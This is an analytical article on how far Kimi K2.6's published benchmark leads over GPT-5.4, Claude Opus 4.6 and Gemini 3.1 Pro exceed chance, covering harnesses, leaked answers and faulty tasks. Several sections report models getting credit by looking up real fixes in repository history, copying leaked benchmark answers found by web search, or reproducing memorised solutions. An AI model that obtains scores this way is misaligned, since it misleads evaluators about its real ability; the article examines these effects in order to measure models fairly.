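*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) and *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) give the counts for their own benchmarks. The count for SWE-Bench Multilingual comes from Kabir, who built it. *The Tool Decathlon* also lists MCPMark's 127 tasks. The counts for BrowseComp and GPQA-Diamond are second-hand, from *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026). The count of 731 for SWE-Bench Pro is an assumption. Moonshot's release post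 doesn't state which of the benchmark's 1,865 tasks K2.6 attempted, but 1,134 of them are private, which leaves 731.

Only one of the ten gaps is larger than two standard errors, and it is on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. K2.6 trails Gemini 3.1 Pro there by about seven standard errors and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 by nearly four, which is too far behind for chance to explain. K2.6's first place on the same questions with tools is much less certain.

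### K2.6's three wins

On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, K2.6's 1.0-point lead over Opus 4.6 is 25 questions out of 2,500. The standard error of the gap is 1.4 points, or 35 questions. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much nearly half the time.

The lead over GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro is weaker still, at 0.9 points, or about seven tasks, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The lead over Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark is 5.2 points, or 38 tasks, which is two standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap that large between equal models about one time in 22, which just meets the conventional threshold for statistical significance of less than one time in 20.

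On DeepSearchQA, the third win, K2.6's accuracy lead of 19.3 points over GPT-5.4 would exceed two standard errors even if the benchmark had only 50 questions. Its 2.4-point lead over Opus 4.6 would exceed two standard errors only if the benchmark had about 2,000 questions or more.

### What ten runs remove

Moonshot averaged the coding scores over ten runs, which removes most of the luck in the model's attempts but none of the luck in the choice of tasks. The tasks may still happen to suit the model.

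Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the first kind of luck by running six combinations of model and harness ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Devstral-2, an open-weight coding model, averaged 63.5%, with single runs between 61.8% and 65.0% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

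Averaging ten runs reduces the 1.1 points of error from run-to-run variation to about 0.35. But Miller's formula gives Devstral-2 a total standard error of 2.2 points for a single run, and most of that comes from the choice of tasks. Ten runs reduce the total only to about 1.9, and more runs would hardly lower it further. K2.6's coding scores are therefore only somewhat more precise than the table suggests.

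A reader who cares only about these exact tasks can ignore the error from choosing them, but ten runs may still be too few to separate the closest results. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis, a calculation of how much data a test needs, for SWE-Bench Verified. It found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36. K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro is 0.9 points.

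### Comparing the models task by task

The calculations so far treat the two models' results as independent, but both models attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't help show which model is better, so a paired comparison uses only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails.

Suppose K2.6 and GPT-5.4 disagree on 20% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or 146 tasks. If K2.6 leads by about seven tasks, it alone solved about 76 of the 146 and GPT-5.4 alone solved about 70. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. In 146 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √146, or 12. That is 1.7% of 731 tasks, so the standard error of the gap falls from 2.6 points to 1.7.

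K2.6's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 would still be well within what chance could produce. But at the same rate of disagreement, its 5.2-point lead over Opus 4.6 would go from two standard errors to just over three, which is hard to explain by chance.

The 20% is only an illustration, but it is a plausible one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made paired comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For SWE-Bench Pro that would be 1.8 points, equivalent to disagreement on about 24% of the tasks. Wang's rule gives a rough paired comparison from published totals:

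| K2.6's lead | Points | In standard errors, unpaired | In standard errors, by Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools, over Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools, over GPT-5.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools, over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, over GPT-5.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
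| SWE-Bench Pro, over Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

On this reading, K2.6 is probably better than Gemini on both benchmarks and better than Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, but its score on each benchmark is indistinguishable from its closest competitor's. By the same rule, K2.6's loss to Gemini on BrowseComp also looks larger than chance, at about 2.6 standard errors.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. It cancels out the shared difficulty of the tasks, so most of the remaining noise usually comes from random variation between attempts, which averaging over runs reduces. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a gap must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging. Either method alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

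An exact paired comparison needs a list of the tasks each model solved, but Moonshot published only totals. It presumably has the lists for its own runs, including the 24 asterisked scores of closed models. For the scores it copied, it would have to get the lists from whoever ran the tests. Publishing such lists is feasible. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found them for 135 public submissions to SWE-Bench Verified.

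### Related tasks and small benchmarks

Miller's formula can make a score look more precise than it is, because tasks are often related. The 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from only 11 software projects. A model that works well with one project's code scores higher on dozens of tasks.

Qiu uses a standard correction, which multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). m is the number of tasks per project, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between projects. On SWE-Bench Verified, Qiu found a median ρ of 0.034. Even a ρ this small matters when each project has many tasks. SWE-Bench Pro has about 66 per project, so the same ρ would increase its standard error from 1.8 to about 3.3 points.

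SWE-Bench Multilingual has fewer than half as many tasks, but they come from 42 projects, so its error would grow only from 2.4 to about 2.7. It might therefore better predict how a model would do on an unfamiliar project. The correction should matter less for the gap between two models, since a hard project tends to be hard for both. Qiu found that ρ fell to 0.012 after adjusting for task difficulty.

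The formula is also less accurate on small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that ranges meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. This is a minor problem for Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks, and the margins there are well within what chance could produce anyway.

The usual standard error formula is especially misleading near a perfect score. If a model solves all 15 problems on a mathematics exam, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend instead, gives a range from about 80% to 100%.

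### Picking the best of 31 rows

A lead is also less convincing if someone picked it from a long list because it was a lead. K2.6's results include 88 comparisons with a closed model across 31 rows. If all four models were equally good, K2.6 would still lead by two standard errors or more in about two of those comparisons. Its lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro is exactly two standard errors in an unpaired comparison.

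One strict remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. With 88 comparisons, a gap must be at least about 3.4 standard errors to be statistically significant. K2.6's three losses on Humanity's Last Exam without tools meet this threshold, but none of the six leads in the table above does, even by Wang's rule.

First places are especially prone to luck. If four equally good models were compared on 24 benchmarks, each would come first on about six by chance. K2.6 came first on three. The winner on a benchmark usually had some luck, so its score tends to fall on a retest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the term to language model leaderboards.

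K2.6's leads on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and SWE-Bench Pro are close to the average lead that chance alone would produce. If four equally good models took both benchmarks and their errors were independent, the winner would beat the runner-up by an average of 0.7 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 1.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. K2.6 won by 1.0 and 0.9 points, respectively.

Outsiders can't correct for benchmarks that a company ran and left out of its table, because they don't know how many there were. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns about this kind of selection.

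### Errors that more tasks wouldn't reduce

These calculations account only for chance. If one model had a better harness, adding tasks or runs would not remove its advantage. It also would not remove the effects of leaked answers and faulty tasks, both of which are present in SWE-Bench Pro.

SWE-Bench Pro's public software environments include the later history of each project, so a model can look up the real fix with an ordinary command. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared results with and without that history. Removing it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 6.87 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.32, which changed the gap between them by about 3.6 points, more than the 2.6-point standard error. If the history was also available in the runs behind Moonshot's table, K2.6's true lead over Opus 4.6 could be larger or smaller than 5.2 points, depending on how often each model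 looked up the fix.

A later audit, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, leaving 642. Some of the faulty tasks had tests that required something missing from the instructions, and others had instructions that included part of the solution.

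## Questions answered with web search

Two of K2.6's three wins, Humanity's Last Exam with tools and DeepSearchQA, are on tests that let the model search the web before answering. K2.6 comes third on BrowseComp, the other search test with scores for all four models.

Results on search tests are harder to interpret than most because the harness determines which search engine the model uses, how long it can search and what stays in its context window after it has opened a hundred pages. Some of the test answers are also on the web, where the model can find them.

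### The three tests

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from questions that nearly 1,000 specialists sent in. They discarded the questions that leading models of the time could answer. One of the remaining questions is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Most answers are a number, a word or a short phrase, and the rest are multiple choice. Since the same answer can be written in different ways, a second language model compares each response with the official answer. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this.

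BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of questions that each have one short answer. Its writers started with an obscure fact and wrote clues that make it hard to find but easy to check. In one of OpenAI's examples, the answer is a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, got help from ascetics in his backstory and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. Confirming that Plastic Man fits the clues takes a few minutes, but finding him could take hours.

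*DeepSearchQA* (2026) mainly tests whether a model can find a complete list of answers. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues at Google wrote its 900 questions, which cover 17 fields. One question asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. The model has to collect candidates, recognize when two names refer to the same thing and decide when to stop searching. The questions refer to fixed dates or sources so that the answers don't change. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the official answer, and Google dropped the questions that turned out to be ambiguous. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers.

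DeepSearchQA's two main scores are accuracy and F1. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's list of answers exactly matches the official list. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that the model found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a real example from OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026), the question was which universities appeared in three different QS rankings for 2021, and the right answer was Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. A model answered Harvard and Yale, which gave it a precision of 1, a recall of 2/5 and an F1 of 0.57. A model that named all five universities and one wrong one would have an F1 of 0.91. Both answers count as zero for accuracy.

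Moonshot also reports an item F1 of 80.8 on WideSearch, a benchmark by ByteDance researchers in which the model fills in a large table. Item F1 is calculated from individual cells, so a model can score well without completing any table correctly.

### A K2.6 run, step by step

On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the harness gives K2.6 the question and access to a search engine, a web browser and a code interpreter. In each step, K2.6 can use up to 49,152 tokens to reason and then either answer or request a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness adds the result to the conversation and K2.6 begins the next step. The maximum generation length is 262,144 tokens, enough for five full-length steps or hundreds of short ones.

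Web pages are long, so the conversation can outgrow the context window. Once the conversation passes a threshold, which Moonshot doesn't specify, the harness deletes all tool messages except those from the latest round. K2.6 then has to reopen any earlier page it still needs.

The footnotes, which also accompany the model card on Hugging Face, give a different rule for each of the three tests. On BrowseComp, Moonshot used a "discard-all" strategy, as it had for K2.5. The harness deletes the whole history of tool use, and the model starts again from the question. This may help when there is one hidden fact to find, because the model can abandon a wrong guess, but it would be a poor way to build a long list. On DeepSearchQA, Moonshot deleted nothing and counted any task that outgrew the context window as a failure.

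Anthropic's harness summarized earlier text instead of deleting it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, it did this every 50,000 tokens, long before the context window was full.

| Test | Kimi K2.6, when the context gets too long | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Keeps only the latest round of tool messages | Summarizes, up to 3 million tokens in total |
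| BrowseComp | Discards all tool messages and starts again | Summarizes, up to 10 million tokens in total |
| DeepSearchQA | Fails the task | Summarizes, up to 10 million tokens in total |
| WideSearch | Keeps only the latest round of tool messages | – |

The token limits for Opus 4.6 and K2.6 aren't directly comparable. Opus 4.6's limit covers all the tokens it uses for a question, across all its summaries, while K2.6's limit of 262,144 on Humanity's Last Exam applies to the tokens it generates. Moonshot gives no total for K2.6 on BrowseComp, where the model could in principle have started again many times.

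### Close results on two tests

On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, K2.6 scores 54.0, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 53.0, GPT-5.4 at 52.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 51.4. Without tools it scores lowest of the four, so its first place depends on search and code. Its lead over Opus 4.6 is small enough to be due to chance.

On BrowseComp, Gemini scores 85.9%, followed by Opus 4.6 at 83.7%, K2.6 at 83.2% and GPT-5.4 at 82.7%. K2.6 answered about 34 fewer questions correctly than Gemini, about six fewer than Opus 4.6 and about six more than GPT-5.4.

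The token limit changes scores by much more than these margins. Opus 4.6 scored 75.8 on BrowseComp with a limit of 1 million tokens, 79.9 with 3 million and 83.7 with 10 million. Anthropic found that most questions don't reach the limit and that the gain comes from the very hard ones. At 3 million tokens, Opus 4.6 would have been last in Moonshot's row. A customer who won't pay for millions of tokens per question should therefore not expect the published score, and the same may be true of K2.6.

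The label "max effort" in Moonshot's table is also slightly misleading here. Anthropic set the effort to maximum but turned Opus 4.6's thinking off for BrowseComp because the model did better without it, while K2.6 ran with thinking on. GPT-5.4 used ChatGPT's search tool, which OpenAI warns can differ slightly from the search it sells to developers.

The comparison may still be fair despite these differences, since each company presumably looked for settings that suited its model. But a business that connects K2.6 to its own search engine may get a different score.

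### Can the DeepSearchQA gaps be real?

K2.6's accuracy on DeepSearchQA is 83.0, compared with 80.6 for Opus 4.6, 63.7 for GPT-5.4 and 60.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results are strange given those on BrowseComp, where all four models score within 3.2 points of one another and Gemini is first.

One number in Moonshot's table is wrong, and the error understates K2.6's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moonshot lists an F1 of 81.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gupta and colleagues reported the same score for a different system, the Gemini Deep Research Agent, in January 2026, a month before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's own F1 was 75.8, so K2.6 leads it by 16.7 points, not 10.6.

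Moonshot copied the closed models' scores from Anthropic, but Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns, ran the tests on GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Anthropic therefore couldn't have handicapped either model, and Kaggle had no obvious reason to handicap Gemini.

| Model | Who ran the test | F1 | Accuracy | Average F1 when not fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 92.5 | 83.0 | 56 |
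| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 91.3 | 80.6 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kaggle | 78.6 | 63.7 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kaggle | 75.8 | 60.2 | 39 |

The last column follows from the other two scores. K2.6 got 9.5 points of F1 from the 17% of questions it didn't answer perfectly, which is 56% of the 17 points available. GPT-5.4 and Gemini made more mistakes than K2.6, and worse ones.

The two models tested by their own makers score above 80, while the two tested by Kaggle score in the low 60s. There are several reasons to think the test setup explains much of the difference, though it could be a coincidence.

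Moonshot's older model, K2.5, is 7.8 points behind GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp but 13.4 points ahead of it on DeepSearchQA accuracy. DeepSearchQA tests finding complete lists, which is a different skill from finding one hidden fact, as in BrowseComp. Moonshot may have trained its models especially well for finding lists, but a 21-point swing between two search tests is a lot to attribute to training.

Claude's scores changed even more abruptly. When Kaggle tested Claude Opus 4.5 for the DeepSearchQA paper, the model got 24.0% of the questions fully right and more than half completely wrong. A few months later, Opus 4.6 scored 80.6 in Anthropic's own test. Anthropic also ran both models on BrowseComp and reported an improvement of about 20 points for the same average number of tokens, so most of the 57-point rise on DeepSearchQA probably came from the better harness.

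OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, tested this more directly. It kept the model fixed and varied the search engine and the number of turns the model could use for searching. The table shows accuracy with one of the search engines, Parallel, for models newer than those in Moonshot's table.

| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.8 | 58.0 | 77.0 |
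| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7 | 59.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.5 | 49.5 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.0 | 51.5 | 64.0 |

Going from 5 turns to 25 raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy by 19.0 points, almost exactly K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Opus 5 with one turn but lower with 25. Changing the search engine made less difference than adding turns, with Opus 5 scoring 77.0 using Parallel and 70.5 using Exa at 25 turns. The cost per question with Parallel rose from $0.12 at one turn to $3.32 at 25.

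OpenRouter gave the models only excerpts from search results. They couldn't open full pages or run code, so their scores should be lower than in a harness that allows both. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 75.0 with OpenAI's own search. Although it is a later model, its score suggests that 63.7 is a low estimate of what GPT-5.4 could do with good tools.

Kaggle's earlier tests show one way a harness can lower a model's score. A question about the punctuality of American airports required data from an Excel file. GPT-5 Pro found the file, reported that it couldn't open Excel files and gave up. The Gemini agent ran into the same file but kept looking elsewhere and got a partly correct answer. K2.6 had a tool for running code, which can usually read such a file. The harness only partly explains GPT-5 Pro's failure, because GPT-5 Pro could also have kept looking.

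Meta's tests also produced a lower score for Opus 4.6 than Anthropic's did. *Life After Llama*, an article about Meta's model Muse Spark, reports that Muse Spark scored 74.8 on DeepSearchQA in these tests and Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. The article doesn't specify whether the scores are F1 or accuracy, but 73.7 is below both of Anthropic's scores. Meta seems unlikely to have chosen a low number on purpose, because its general rule, according to its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, is to use the higher of a competitor's published score and Meta's own measurement. If 73.7 is the accuracy score, it is about seven points below Anthropic's result for the same model at the same effort.

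However, Moonshot's own setup was strict. It counted any task that outgrew K2.6's context window as a failure, while Opus 4.6 could summarize and continue for up to 10 million tokens. K2.6 still got 83% of the questions fully right, and it might have scored higher with a way to recover from a full context window.

I would therefore treat the DeepSearchQA row as two separate comparisons.

 

K2.6 leads Opus 4.6 by 2.4 points on 900 questions, which is about 1.3 standard errors, and both makers gave their models good tools, so the two models are roughly level. Its lead over GPT-5.4 and Gemini is far too large to be chance, but nobody has run the models in the same harness, and a difference in search budget alone could produce a gap of that size. A company choosing a model for this kind of research should test the candidates with its own search tools before relying much on the published gap.

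### Many copies at once

Moonshot reports a second BrowseComp score for K2.6, 86.3, with the model running as an agent swarm. In this mode, one copy of the model splits the task into parts and hands them to other copies, which work at the same time. K2.6 can use up to 300 of these sub-agents and 4,000 steps in total, up from 100 and 1,500 for K2.5. Moonshot doesn't report how many sub-agents K2.6 used on BrowseComp or how much each question cost.

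K2.6's 86.3 with an agent swarm is the highest BrowseComp score in Moonshot's table. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9 without a swarm, and Moonshot left the swarm row empty for all three closed models. Anthropic had already published a score for Opus 4.6 that would have fit that row. After a correction in March, that score was 86.57, or about three more correct answers than K2.6 out of 1,266 questions.

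Anthropic's system is similar. A coordinating copy of Opus 4.6 has no search tools and can only assign work to sub-agents. Each sub-agent can search, open pages and run code, and has its own context of 200,000 tokens. The coordinator summarizes its context every 50,000 tokens and has a total limit of 1 million tokens.

| BrowseComp | One agent | Several agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.2 | 86.3 | 3.1 |
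| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 2.8 |

Both models gain about three points, so Moonshot's swarm has no clear advantage over Anthropic's on this test. The gain is modest for a method that can use hundreds of sub-agents. Speed may be a better reason to use a swarm, since the sub-agents work in parallel, but neither company reports how long its BrowseComp runs took.

Anthropic also tried several agents on DeepSearchQA, which raised Opus 4.6's F1 from 91.3 to 92.5. K2.6 got the same score with only one agent, but a customer who cares only about the quality of the answer has no reason to prefer either model on this evidence.

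### Answers that are already online

Researchers quote benchmark questions in papers and copy whole benchmarks to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. A model that searches for the distinctive wording of a question may find a page with the official answer and get full credit for copying it. The problem gets worse over time as more copies appear.

OpenAI distributes BrowseComp in encrypted form to make the answers harder to find online, but some have leaked anyway. DeepSearchQA has less protection, because Google's *deepsearchqa* page on Hugging Face offers the full benchmark as an ordinary spreadsheet. OpenRouter warns that models may also memorize public questions in training, which no search filter can prevent.

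Testers can block sites known to contain benchmark answers, check afterwards what the model read, or do both. OpenAI blocked such sites when it ran GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp, using a longer list than for its previous model. Anthropic blocked sites for Humanity's Last Exam and also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript. Staff then checked the suspicious ones by hand and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

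Better detection later found a few cases that Anthropic had missed:

| Claude Opus 4.6 | First published | Corrected | Newly flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1 | 53.0 | 3 |
| BrowseComp, one agent | 83.97 | 83.73 | 3 |
| BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81 | 86.57 | 11 |

The two BrowseComp corrections are the same size, three answers each, because Anthropic handled them differently. It marked the three single-agent answers as wrong, but it reran the 11 multi-agent questions with the leaks blocked. Opus 4.6 still got eight of them right, so most of the leaked answers had made no difference to the score. If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the multi-agent score would have been about 85.9, and K2.6's swarm would have been ahead.

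Moonshot's footnotes for K2.6 mention neither blocked sites nor a check of the transcripts. However, in its notes to the November 2025 results for an earlier model, K2 Thinking, Moonshot wrote that it had blocked Hugging Face during testing because searches there could leak answers. On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, K2 Thinking with tools scored 44.9 with the block and 51.3 without it.

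That is a difference of 6.4 points from one website, more than six times K2.6's lead over Opus 4.6. Moonshot probably kept a similar block when it tested K2.6 five months later, since the effect was so large, but it didn't confirm this in the footnotes. Even with the block, a few leaks from other sites could affect the comparison, because K2.6 leads Opus 4.6 by only 25 questions and Anthropic removed the cases it found from its own model's score.

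### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Some of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that develops AI for science, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. The exam's makers then had experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and the experts disagreed with the official answer about 18% of the time. The makers put this rate at about 15% for the whole public exam. An expert who disagrees isn't always right, so these figures are not exact error rates.

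The way the makers chose the questions helps explain the errors. They kept questions that the best models got wrong, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong if the official answer is false, so selecting for difficulty also selected for false answers. FutureHouse also pointed out that reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. These errors lower all four models' scores, so most of the effect cancels out when comparing them. But 15% of 2,500 questions is 375, and K2.6 leads by 25 questions, so a model could come first just because its wrong answers match the official ones more often.

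Web search makes faulty questions a bigger problem, because a model that reads the research literature carefully should reject a false official answer and lose the point, while one that finds a leaked copy of the exam will get it. A high score on these questions therefore suggests leaked answers more than good research.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. It should measure a model's knowledge more accurately, but it is too small to distinguish models with scores this close. For two models that score around 54%, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.2 points, compared with 1.4 on the full exam.

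## Fixing and writing software

K2.6's remaining win is on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, where it solved 58.6% of the tasks, ahead of GPT-5.4 (57.7%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (54.2%) and Opus 4.6 (53.4%). It finished slightly behind both Opus 4.6 and Gemini on two related tests, SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Multilingual. It is odd that K2.6 beat Opus 4.6 by five points on one test of software repair but trailed it on two others, and the reason affects how significant the win is.

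### From bug report to hidden tests

All three tests descend from SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its 2,294 tasks come from the public history of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts from an issue, usually a user's report of a fault, that the project had already resolved. The model gets the issue and the code as it was just before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

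One task is to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Django's check on new usernames accepts names that end in a line break because its search pattern uses `$`, which matches both the end of a text and the spot just before a final line break. The human fix replaced `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only the very end.

The model never sees the tests that grade its work. They check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken, and one failed test fails the task. The project's programmers wrote these tests to check their own solution, so they can misgrade a different one.

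### Three sets of tasks

In 2024, OpenAI tried to clean up SWE-Bench by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from it. The 500 tasks they kept make up SWE-Bench Verified. According to Deng and colleagues, 161 of the 500 need a change of only one or two lines.

SWE-bench Multilingual uses the same format but has no Python tasks. SWE-bench Pro has larger tasks, some of them in Python. It excludes changes of fewer than ten lines and includes new features as well as repairs.

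| | Verified | Multilingual | Pro, public set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 300 | 731 |
| Projects | 12 | 42 | 11 |
| Languages | Python | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby, Rust | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript |
| Average human solution | 17 lines, in a sample | – | 107 lines in four files |

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) lists the languages in Multilingual. The 17-line figure comes from a sample of 95 Verified tasks that the research group METR studied.

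Pro also has some protection against leaked solutions. Its public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons, but this protection is weak because the code is still on the open web.

SWE-Bench Pro also has 276 private tasks from the code of 18 startups, which no model should have seen. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks but 17.8% of the private ones, and GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 15.7%. The private tasks may be harder, so these drops don't prove that the models had memorized public solutions. A K2.6 score on the private tasks would be more convincing than its score on the public ones, but Moonshot's table doesn't include one.

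### One task in Moonshot's harness

Deng and colleagues published one Pro task in full. It comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project to create a web page for every book ever published. Open Library gets missing details about books from Amazon and the ISBNdb database, and the task is to add Google Books as a fallback.

The task also includes a list of requirements, such as that the software must log a warning and add nothing if Google Books returns several matches for a single book number. A second list gives the names and locations of the new functions, because the hidden tests call them by name. Without these lists, a model often lacks the information needed to pass the tests. When Deng and colleagues removed both lists across the benchmark, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4.

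Moonshot ran K2.6 in its own harness, adapted from the open-source SWE-agent. According to the model card on Hugging Face, the model has six tools. The descriptions below are of SWE-agent's matching tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| bash | Runs a command, such as a text search or a test |
| view | Shows a file with line numbers, or lists a folder |
| createfile | Makes a new file |
| insert | Adds text after a given line |
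| strreplace | Replaces one passage with another |
| submit | Ends the attempt |

Moonshot hasn't published logs of K2.6's attempts, but a run on the Open Library task would go roughly like this. K2.6 uses bash to find the code that handles Amazon lookups, then views the files. It edits the four files named in the requirements with strreplace, which in SWE-agent works only if the old passage matches the file exactly and appears there once. If even one space is wrong, the edit fails and K2.6 has to try again. It can run the project's existing tests and write new ones. When it calls submit, the grader applies the changes and runs the hidden tests. If K2.6's code accepted the first of several Google Books matches, the feature would work for most books, but the attempt would probably get no credit.

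Moonshot averaged ten such runs, so the 58.6 is a typical result and not the best of ten. A task that K2.6 solves in seven of the ten runs adds 0.7 to its total of solved tasks.

Moonshot doesn't report how many steps K2.6 could take, and this limit can greatly affect the score. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the public tasks with at most 50 steps and $2 per task. It scores 42.7% on the leaderboard that Deng and colleagues maintain, which allows 250 steps and has no cost cap.

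### Why OpenAI stopped using Verified

GPT-5.4 has no score on Verified because OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) gives two reasons and recommends Pro instead. Moonshot tested Gemini itself on Multilingual, but doesn't explain why it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 on Verified.

OpenAI's first reason was faulty tests. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless it happens to use that name. In another, the original programmers had fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all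 three even though the model gets the description of only one.

The second reason was that models had memorized parts of some solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and all three could give details of some solutions. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the Django username fix, including the line numbers.

The first finding helps explain why the scores on Verified are so close. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6. Opus 4.6 (80.8), Gemini (80.6) and K2.6 (80.2) are all just below that level, which leaves little room to separate them.

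Newer models have passed it. *Section 6*, part of a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a score of 93.9 for that model, which means it must have solved at least 50 of the 82 faulty tasks. It could have remembered the solutions or correctly guessed what the tests required. According to *SWE-bench*, from the same notes, Anthropic argued at length that memorized solutions don't explain the improvement.

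Epoch AI once estimated a lower share of flawed tasks, 5% to 10%, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Why K2.6 leads Opus 4.6 only on Pro

Outside testers have also run the closed models on Pro. The table puts their results beside Moonshot's three rows.

| Test | Harness | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Moonshot's table | Various | 80.2 | – | 80.8 | 80.6 |
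| Multilingual, Moonshot's table | Various | 76.7 | – | 77.8 | 76.9\* |
| Pro, Moonshot's table | Various | 58.6 | 57.7 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| Pro, leaderboard | mini-SWE-agent | – | 59.1 | 51.9 | 46.1 |
| Pro, Center for AI Safety | Terminus-2 | – | 50.5 | 56.7 | – |

Some of the contrast may be due to chance. K2.6's score relative to Opus 4.6 is 5.8 points higher on Pro than on Verified. The standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points, or 2.5 if Wang's rule for paired comparisons holds. The difference is therefore between 1.6 and 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

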